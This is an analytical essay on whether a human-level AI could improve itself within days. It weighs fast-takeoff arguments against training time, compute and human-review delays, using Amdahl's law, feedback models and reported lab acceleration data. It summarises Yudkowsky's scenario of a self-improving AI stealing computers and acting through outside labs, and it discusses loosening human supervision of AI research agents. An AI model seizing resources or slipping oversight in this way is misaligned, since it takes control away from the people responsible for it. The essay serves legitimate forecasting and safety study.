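# Why a new human-level AI could not improve itself within days or weeks: training time, real-world interaction and grounding

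## The claim of improvement within days, and the case against it

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. People discussed the idea long before any machine could attempt it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Parts of this process are now routine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck.

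Here, "human-level AI" means only an AI that can do AI research about as well as a skilled human researcher. Many writers expect an intelligence explosion once such an AI exists, a period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI is improving AI. Some of them think it could be over in days or weeks. Others reply that training, experience and hardware all take too long for that.

### The fast claim

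The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

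Good's famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion gives no timescale. An earlier version, in Good (1962), has more steps. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and only then ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Much of the later case against a fast explosion concerns how long this education would take.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) imagined an AI project reaching a level where the system starts a series of self-improvements that does not level off. He wrote that the time from then to superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". A later Astral Codex Ten post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives his range as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts the clock. The fast claim, fairly stated, is that days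 are a real possibility that no known obstacle excludes, rather than a confident forecast.

One of his reasons is the speed of electronics. A human neuron fires around a hundred times a second, so a thought that takes a second can have at most about a hundred steps in sequence. An ordinary 2013 processor performs roughly 10^14 sequential operations a day. Software that could do research at all might do a great deal of it overnight.

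Another reason is that small, fast gains compound. Suppose an AI can choose between an investment that multiplies its ability by 100 in a year and one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. If it can reinvest the gains, the hourly option multiplies its ability by about 6,300 over the 8,760 hours of a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its own algorithms and rent or steal existing computers first, and to turn to chip factories last because of their long delays.

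He also saw a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each improvement in our ancestors' brains, so he found no sign of sharply diminishing returns there. And humans have never been able to use what they learn from science to make their neurons faster or their brains larger, whereas an AI could do something similar to itself.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that fast thinking may be of little use without fast instruments. In his own scenario, the AI has to wait after emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which have a seventy-two-hour turnaround. He granted that building new sensors and tools is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm. But he pictured the AI as a civilization thinking at high speed in a box with a slow internet connection, and expected it to find faster ways of acting on the world before much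 outside time had passed.

All of this assumes an AI that improves by editing its own code. In the blog essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky predicted a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory the way human researchers do. A commenter objected that a real AI's working code would probably be small and already well optimized, and that its mind would come from a learning process. The commenter was closer to the truth about the systems that companies build today.

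### How developers build and run a model

A present-day language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program that specifies these operations is fairly short. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, which nobody writes by hand.

Pretraining sets most of a model's weights. Developers start with random weights and run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Thousands of chips can share the work of a single adjustment, but each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one. The adjustments therefore have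 to happen in order, which takes time that adding more machines cannot remove. For the largest models, a whole training run lasts weeks to months.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. Each attempt gets a score, which may come from a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. If an attempt takes an hour, the model can't learn from its result until the hour is up.

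A model's weights normally stay fixed during inference, when the finished model is run to do work, so a clever method that a model finds in one session does not automatically carry over to the next. Chen and colleagues sort the changes that can occur during use by how long they last. Revisions to an answer vanish with the episode, and updates to the weights persist for a session. Changes to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory stores and code that surround the model, can accumulate indefinitely. A model can edit its harness quickly because the harness is ordinary text and code. Such editing is the closest current practice to Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program.

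Training, inference and research experiments all use compute, meaning time on specialized chips. A company that uses more compute for one has less for the others.

### The argument against days

Put as premises, the case against improvement within days runs like this:

1. A substantially more capable system needs new training, because ability sits in the weights.
2. Training takes serial time, and so does gathering the experience to train on.
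3. Some of that experience, and some of the checks on whether a system has learned the right thing, can come only from the physical world and from other people.
4. Every running copy of a system needs chips, and chips take far longer to make and install than software takes to copy.

A development cycle is the time from an improvement in an AI's research ability to the point when the resulting better successor starts doing research. If the premises hold, a cycle takes months or longer, so the first human-level AI cannot produce a series of ever-better successors within a week.

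The need for new training looks like the easiest of these to challenge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several ways AI could contribute to further AI progress: better chips and chip designs, a cheaper or more effective pretraining process, fine-tuning (a further round of training on an existing model), and changes to the harness. Fine-tuning and harness changes do not require a large training run from scratch. A defender of the argument has to say that these quicker methods stop producing gains early on. If they could make a human-level AI researcher much more capable, the slow steps would delay only the improvements after that.

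The published evidence suggests, though not decisively, that the gains from self-improvement run out. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed is what they call bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard and then levels off. They found few examples of a closed loop that also changes its own standard for judging improvement. They add that outsiders can see only what leading companies choose to publish. This gap matters because a stronger loop would appear first at those companies.

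Even if all its premises are granted, the argument only sets a minimum length for each cycle. It doesn't limit how much the AI could improve in one cycle. A company might wait four months for a training run to finish and then find that the successor is much further ahead than anyone had expected. To people outside the company, that could look like an overnight change.

### Where the argument came from

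In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) examined what some AI researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the supposed mistake of thinking that a learning machine could improve itself without limit. They could point to programs such as AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts and heuristics, and which started well but then stalled. Hall thought "fallacy" was too strong a word, because the scientific community keeps learning with no visible limit, and a machine that emulated the community should be able to do the same.

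That answer gave Hall a reason to expect a slow start. If open-ended improvement takes a community of researchers, a single human-level AI is not enough, and someone must first raise many AIs to the level of research scientists. He noted that people need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field (a point close to Turing's proposal of a "child machine" that people would educate). Theories of mind would take time to develop and more time to turn into software, and the early versions would be full of bugs. Hall also distinguished processing speed from the ability to learn. He estimated that ten years of hardware progress would let a human-level AI take a college course in ten minutes, but a sped-up machine of average human intelligence might just get a lot of work done without causing a takeoff.

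Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems took on. His point about years of schooling has also weakened, because developers can copy a trained model as soon as training ends. His point about the time it takes to turn an idea into a working, tested system has held up better.

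A few years later, the futurist Anders Sandberg attended a workshop on intelligence explosions and was struck by how confident people were about the speed, whether they expected it to be fast or slow. He asked the Extropy email list what the key limit is on how fast intelligence can amplify itself. His candidates were economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware demands relative to available hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. The list includes most of the bottlenecks in the premises above in some form, but not training time, which makes sense because nobody in 2011 was spending months training a language model.

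In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to all of these objections. They argued that funding would be plentiful because governments and companies would race to invest in a working human-level AI, and that cleverer experimenters might find ways around slow experiments. Bandwidth between machines would matter little, they wrote, because research splits into parts that separate workers can handle. They also argued that signals in the brain are slow enough that a switch to silicon could give a thousandfold speedup before the speed of light became a limit. They conceded more on hardware. If the first such AI needed a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of them with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. They thought this would slow only the early stages.

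I think their reply to software complexity is the weakest if the question is whether an AI could improve itself within days. They wrote that an AI that could not improve its own software could develop faster hardware instead. But that requires chip research and manufacture, which are slow. Yudkowsky's AI avoids this delay by working on its software, so the two best-known defences of the explosion rely on different routes.

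Loosemore and Goertzel, however, were not really defending the claim that an AI could improve itself within days. They measured time from when a sufficiently capable AI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory, and they counted any rise to between a hundred and a thousand times human ability as an explosion, so even a rise that took a century would count.

### Whether, how fast, and how broadly

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether self-improvement accelerates, how fast it could go, and how many fields it would reach.

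Yudkowsky's own account of the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942 helps distinguish the first two. A reactor's k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, and the reaction grows when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If k had still been 1.0006 but all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times faster, even though the multiplication was the same. Yudkowsky suggested that the slow construction of sensors and tools might slow an intelligence explosion in the way the delayed neutrons slowed the reactor.

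Training time and the wait for experience are delays of this kind. They affect how fast improvement could go but don't determine whether it accelerates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can be faster than exponential even when every cycle takes the same time. Better algorithms might also shorten training, and some models of retraining include this possibility.

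The supply of chips affects both how fast AI progress goes and whether its acceleration is self-sustaining. If better algorithms keep producing gains on a roughly fixed stock of chips, a shortage of new ones only slows progress. But if each further gain needs more chips than the last, progress can accelerate only as fast as factories can supply them, and the acceleration is no longer self-sustaining.

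The premise about the world and other people affects how quickly an AI could improve, but it mostly affects how many fields it could improve in. Yudkowsky contrasted theoretical mathematics, where thinking is nearly the only limit, with high-energy physics, which has to wait for particle accelerators. An AI could advance quickly in mathematics and still be slow in particle physics. This supports the case against improvement within days by showing that some fields would stay slow, but it also weakens that case. AI research is largely programming and experiments on chips, so an AI may not need progress in a slow field such as particle physics to improve itself. Anyone arguing against improvement within days has to show that better AI research in particular requires some slow form of experience.

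Loosemore and Goertzel contrasted a first doubling of intelligence that takes five years with one that takes two months. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, which would take twenty months at a steady two months each. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the rise would take just under four months. However fast the later doublings were, the total could not fall below the two months of the first. A two-month first doubling therefore rules out a thousandfold rise within days, but not within a year. Yudkowsky put the reaction time of governments at weeks or months, so even this slower rise could be well under way before a government had done much about it.

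## How the length of a development cycle limits the speed of self-improvement

Suppose a development cycle takes 180 days. Researchers spend the first 90 looking for improvements and testing them, and the company spends the other 90 training a new model that includes those improvements. If an AI did the research 100 times faster, the research would take 0.9 days but the training would still take 90, so the cycle would fall from 180 days to about 91. Making the research another thousand times faster would save less than a day.

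Engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.5 and s = 100 the answer is 1.98. No value of s gets it to 2, because the other half of the cycle hasn't changed.

The result depends heavily on how the cycle is split between research and training. If research took 162 of the 180 days and training only 18, the same AI would cut the cycle to just under 20 days. But the original example overstates the speedup, because some research time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If 30 of its 90 research days are spent waiting and only the other 60 speed up, the cycle takes about 121 days.

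Companies also overlap the two stages. Researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains, so new models can appear more often than every 91 days. But each improvement still takes 90 days of training to reach a successor. That delay limits recursive self-improvement however often new models appear, because a better AI can't start work on its own successor until it exists.

Amdahl's law still allows one kind of fast explosion, in which each new model is a much larger improvement on the last. A company with AI researchers that work 100 times faster could keep them working for the whole 90 days that the previous model spends in training, instead of stopping after a day, and put the equivalent of 9,000 days of research into the next model. How much this would improve the successor depends on how quickly research gets harder and whether the company has enough chips to test all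 the ideas.

### A model of many cycles

Amdahl's law deals with a single cycle, while *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when each cycle's gains feed into the next after a delay.

The model tracks a quantity x, which measures how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 in x means that the same tasks cost about 1% less. Progress at any moment is the product of three things: a baseline rate of research r, a factor f(x) that shrinks as the easy improvements run out, and a boost from AI. The boost depends on how capable the AI was some time ago, since a recent improvement hasn't yet reached the researchers:

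dx/dt = r × f(x) × exp(Φ(x at time t − τ))

Here τ is the delay between an improvement and the rise in research productivity it causes, which is close to what the previous section called a development cycle. Φ is the strength of the AI boost.

Two more quantities determine whether the feedback amplifies. The realized gain, g, is how much a small rise in x raises later research productivity. Burtsev splits it into the gain possible without obstacles and the fraction of that gain that is realized in the development process. Code that nobody has time to review lowers this fraction, as do good ideas that never make it into the next model. A laboratory with many people can still have a high fraction if they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

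The other quantity is the hardening of the research frontier, σ. It is the rate at which further research becomes less productive as x rises. Burtsev calls the ratio of the two the reproduction number:

R = g / σ

R works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A small gain leads to a larger one later if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. A company that doubles its research budget will progress faster, but in the simplest version of the model R stays the same, because the extra research speeds up the gains and the rise in difficulty of further gains equally.

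To find how fast a gain can grow, suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call this lead ξ, and let v be the current speed of progress. The lead shrinks because the laboratory reaches the harder problems sooner, and it grows because the better AI eventually helps with research:

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(now) + vg × ξ(τ ago)

If the lead grows exponentially at a rate λ, substituting it into this equation and dividing by vσ gives

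1 + λ/(vσ) = R × exp(−λτ)

When λ is positive, the left side is more than 1, so the right side must be too, which is possible only if λ is below ln(R)/τ. As research gets faster, vσ grows, the term λ/(vσ) shrinks towards zero, and λ approaches ln(R)/τ from below. In this limit, each gain leads to another R times as large after one delay, and more research effort cannot shorten that delay.

The shortest possible doubling time for a lead is therefore τ × ln(2)/ln(R). Some values:

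| Reproduction number R | Delay of 90 days | Delay of 30 days | Delay of 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 342 days | 114 days | 27 days |
| 2 | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| 10 | 27 days | 9 days | 2 days |

For a lead to double every week with a 90-day delay, R must be about 7,400. An improvement that cut the cost of research by 0.01% would then have to lead, three months later, to another that cut it by more than half. The required R falls to about 20 with a 30-day delay and to 2 with a 7-day delay.

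The delay τ matters more than R in this formula. Halving τ doubles the maximum growth rate, whereas R must be squared to have the same effect. An argument against improvement within days that rests on this model therefore depends mainly on how long τ is.

### What the model assumes

The formula for λ is a local approximation that holds for small gains over a period in which R, the delay and the speed of progress hardly change. An R of 7,400 would immediately violate that condition, so the number is better read as a sign of how far a weekly doubling is from ordinary feedback than as a threshold that could be measured.

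Burtsev also fixes the delay at half a year in his main scenarios, a figure he considers plausible but doesn't derive from data. A more capable AI might shorten it, for instance by finding ways to train with less compute.

The delay also matters little when research is slow. In his reference scenario without AI feedback, reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 24 years, a figure he took from surveys of experts. If R were 2 at that pace, a lead would take about 9 years to double with the half-year delay and 8.3 years without it. The length of a cycle becomes the main limit only after research has become very fast. The fast claim is about that situation, so the model is relevant to it, but the model also implies that a company could shorten its cycles today and see little benefit.

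A real laboratory has more than one delay, too. Changes to a model's harness can take effect within a day, while a new training run takes months. The same equation extends to two loops. In the limit of fast research, the growth rate solves

1 = R₁ × exp(−λτ₁) + R₂ × exp(−λτ₂)

Suppose the harness loop takes one day and has an R of 0.5, and the training loop takes 90 days and has an R of 1. Neither loop would amplify a lead on its own, but together they would double it about every 91 days. If the harness loop's R were 1.2 instead, a lead would double in under four days, however long training takes. The argument against improvement within days therefore depends on the harness loop's R staying below 1. The levelling-off that Chen and colleagues found is only weak evidence that it would, since none of the systems they surveyed was a human-level AI researcher.

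Burtsev's simulations also show that a development delay does not set a minimum time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the most extreme simulation, the AI passes his threshold for AGI after 4.5 years and his threshold for superintelligence 0.45 years later, compared with 72 years when there is no feedback. Progress was already fast when the AI reached the first threshold. The interval could be shorter than the half-year delay because improvements made before that threshold were still in development and arrived during the interval.

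These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the hardening, and Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. He also set the two thresholds by hand, at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of the current research paradigm. σ grows without bound near that limit, so R eventually drops below 1 and the explosion ends, unless a new paradigm moves the limit outwards.

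When he links several laboratories together, those with a longer delay can reach superintelligence sooner. In one scenario, closed laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years take about six years to get there from AGI. In another, laboratories that share more of their advances take under three years, even though their delay is 0.5 years and they put less effort into research. None of these open laboratories has an R above 1 by itself at the start, but each one's improvements raise the others' productivity, and the network as a whole amplifies improvements. A single company's cycle time can therefore be a poor guide to how fast the field is moving.

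### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Burtsev gives a threshold but doesn't estimate where AI research stands relative to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a closely related threshold and tries to determine whether companies have reached it.

They ask whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They express the answer in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency, in their model, is how little computing it takes to train an AI to a given level. It feeds back on itself in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further algorithms.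 Acceleration sustains itself if

(effect of efficiency on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. The condition concerns only the abilities that AI research calls for, and other abilities could lag behind.

To put numbers in, they rearrange this as a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

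- The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. They take both to have tripled each year, which makes the return 1.
- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. Models gain about 6.5 points on it for every 2.7-fold increase in effective computing.
- The effect of capability on research effort is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index.

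They then make a rough estimate of the unknown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with AI as without it. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so the most recent points may have raised productivity by more.

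The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole of AI development rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. The threshold could also be higher than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve no faster than before, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

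The condition determines whether growth accelerates but not how long each step takes, because it has no term for delay. The neutron multiplication factor k in Fermi's reactor has the same limitation.

### What the companies' own figures show

Timing a real development cycle is harder than modelling one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research is what companies choose to release. The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to internal data and staff.

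*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified. Their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October of 2026, so Anthropic was finishing a new model every month or two. A development cycle can take longer than that, because cycles can overlap. If an improvement takes four months to go from idea to working successor, and a model is finished every six weeks, about three are in progress at once. Some of these runs might also have been further training of an existing model, which takes less time than starting again.

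Public release dates are a worse guide. A release may not be a new generation of model. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch index. A company can also use a model for research long before selling it, or never sell it at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue from the public models alone that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. He thinks that argument fails when unreleased models are included.

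METR estimated that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* puts AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, and gives an overall range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

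This differs greatly from what people expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Anthropic's estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5 times.

It is still a much smaller change than individual employees describe. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If both figures are right, Amdahl's law can reconcile them, because a process becomes twice as fast overall when about 55% of it gets 12 times faster and the rest stays the same. That share is close to the half-and-half split in the opening example, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The 1.9 is an average over a year, while the 12 applies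 only to the latest model. The faster pace could also come from bigger improvements in each cycle rather than shorter cycles.

The employees' figures are also the weakest part of this evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized its reliance on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Taken at face value, the doubling between the two models would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the models were less than about 4.5 index points apart. Even then, an employee who gets through twice as much work has not necessarily doubled the company's research output.

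METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is evidence that the feedback won't stall soon, but not that cycles could shrink to days, since progress could continue or even accelerate with three-month training runs. Outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

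A faster pace doesn't settle whether R is above 1. Burtsev points out that fast progress can come from a large research effort with weak feedback, and that a process that has just begun to amplify looks like ordinary improvement. AI capabilities have accelerated before for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Distinguishing amplification from ordinary improvement would require knowing whether each improvement in AI research ability leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and a year of data contains only a few cycles.

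### How much of the research AI now does

Anthropic also publishes a measure of AI's role in its research and development, with six levels from no involvement to complete autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

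These figures are Anthropic's own, and its AI did much of the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how staff had done them, and a third rated AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

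The 26% figure is not a valid value for p in Amdahl's formula. If the AI-led tasks took no time and nothing else changed, the process would be at most 1.35 times as fast, which is less than METR's estimate of the actual speedup. But AI also speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead, and the index covers activities rather than the days they take. A company could automate 90% of its research activities and the remaining tenth could still take most of the time.

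OpenAI's 100-fold figure has a similar problem. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding work by AI must have taken up less than 1% of the company's research compute at the start of the six months. By the end, it could have taken up most of that compute or only a few percent. The figure measures how much OpenAI puts into automated research, not how much sooner its next model will arrive.

### Time spent waiting for people

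At Anthropic, people have already become one of the slow steps in development. Claude writes code faster than staff can review it, which the company described as a case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A later Anthropic study of its own workforce found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

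If agents never had to wait for people, those sessions would take a fifth of the time. A company can remove this delay, unlike training time, whenever it decides to trust the AI with less supervision, and competition gives it a reason to. Much of the delay in today's cycles could disappear this way without any technical advance. The remaining time would go to training, experiments and whatever checks the company decided to keep.

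Safety testing lengthens a cycle only if it comes before the company starts using a model for its own research. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4, but such a wait would not slow self-improvement if the company's researchers already had the model. Anthropic's checks on its research agents are quick. According to Mint, an automated monitor reviews every action before it happens, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it analysed in August.

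A mandatory check before internal use, by contrast, would lengthen the cycle. A two-week review would extend the 91-day cycle in the opening example only modestly, to 105 days. But if training and research ever shrank to a few days, the review would become the longest step, and no cycle could take less than two weeks. Under Burtsev's formula, a lead would then double every week only if R were at least 4. A pause in training also lengthens the cycle, for as long as the pause lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down while METR's assessment was under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the assessment showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised new safety measures and a company report on where Anthropic stood against that policy.

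### What researchers expect to hold things back

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how they thought the automation of AI research would go. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 of the interviews included some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

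Participants named compute as a limit in 11 of the interviews and data in 5. Some of those who mentioned compute thought engineers could overcome the limit by building more, while others saw a physical barrier to an explosion. One company researcher described "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" and expected it to go away once models could judge their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and many expected AI to find the ideas harder. That gap may have narrowed since. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

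The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found 10 of the 25 participants through their own contacts and recommendations. One person did most of the coding of the transcripts. With numbers this small, the difference between 11 mentions and 5 doesn't mean much.

Half of the 20 participants who addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep them internal, the wait between finishing a model and releasing it would no longer be part of the development cycle. The study does not list the length of a training run among the constraints. Some participants who named compute may have been thinking partly of training time, since a company can use extra computing either to run more chips at once or to train for longer, and only the longer run adds to the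 delay.

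## Why training takes months, and how far it can be shortened

A company can finish a fixed amount of computing in fewer days by using more chips, so training runs take months partly because of how many chips companies choose to use. How much time extra chips could save depends on what happens inside a single training step.

### One training step

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights once per step. Each step starts with a batch, a sample of the training text split into word fragments called tokens. The network computes its predictions one layer at a time, because each layer works on the output of the layer before it. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Chips that handled different parts of the batch add their gradients together. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the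 combined gradient to update the weights.

A training step can't start until the previous one has updated the weights. Similarly, a hundred people walking down a hill in thick fog can measure the slope where they stand more accurately than one person can, but they can't measure the slope at the next spot until they get there.

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

training time = operations / (chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

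Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. An illustrative training run requires 5 × 10^26 operations and uses 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, the chips together perform 8 × 10^19 useful operations a second and finish in 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

Twice as many chips would finish in 36 days and ten times as many in a week. Developers have relied heavily on adding chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the first Transformer, the 2017 ancestor of today's language models, took 12 hours to train on 8 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on around 16,000. Utilization would collapse long before the number of chips reached 200 million, so that many chips could not finish the illustrative run in under two hours, even though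 the formula implies they could.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The easiest way to keep more chips busy is to give them a larger batch. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, much as a larger poll gives a better estimate of public opinion, and a better estimate lets the optimizer take a larger step. But beyond some size, making the batch larger hardly helps, just as a poll of ten million people is hardly better than a poll of one million.

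McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this happens. They estimated the most that one step with a batch of size B can reduce the error as

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here ΔL_max is the reduction a perfect gradient would give, and B_noise is roughly the batch size at which the random error in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress from each step when B is far below B_noise, but mostly wastes computation when B is far above it.

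For a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples the model processes, E:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach a given level of performance, however large the batches. E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it, however many steps that took. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. The equation gives these values:

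| Batch size | Steps | Examples, and so computation |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |
| The critical size | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |

If a company already training at the critical batch size made its batches ten times larger, it would cut the steps by only 45% and do 5.5 times as much computation. Even larger batches could never cut the steps by more than half.

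The minimum number of steps limits how short training can be. If a run needs at least 200,000 steps and each takes at least 5 seconds, the run takes at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, however many chips it uses. In the 72-day example, 200,000 steps would take about 31 seconds each, so extra chips could make the run at most about six times faster.

### Recent measurements

McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size varies by task, from about 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. They proposed predicting it from the noise in the gradient, which takes little compute to measure.

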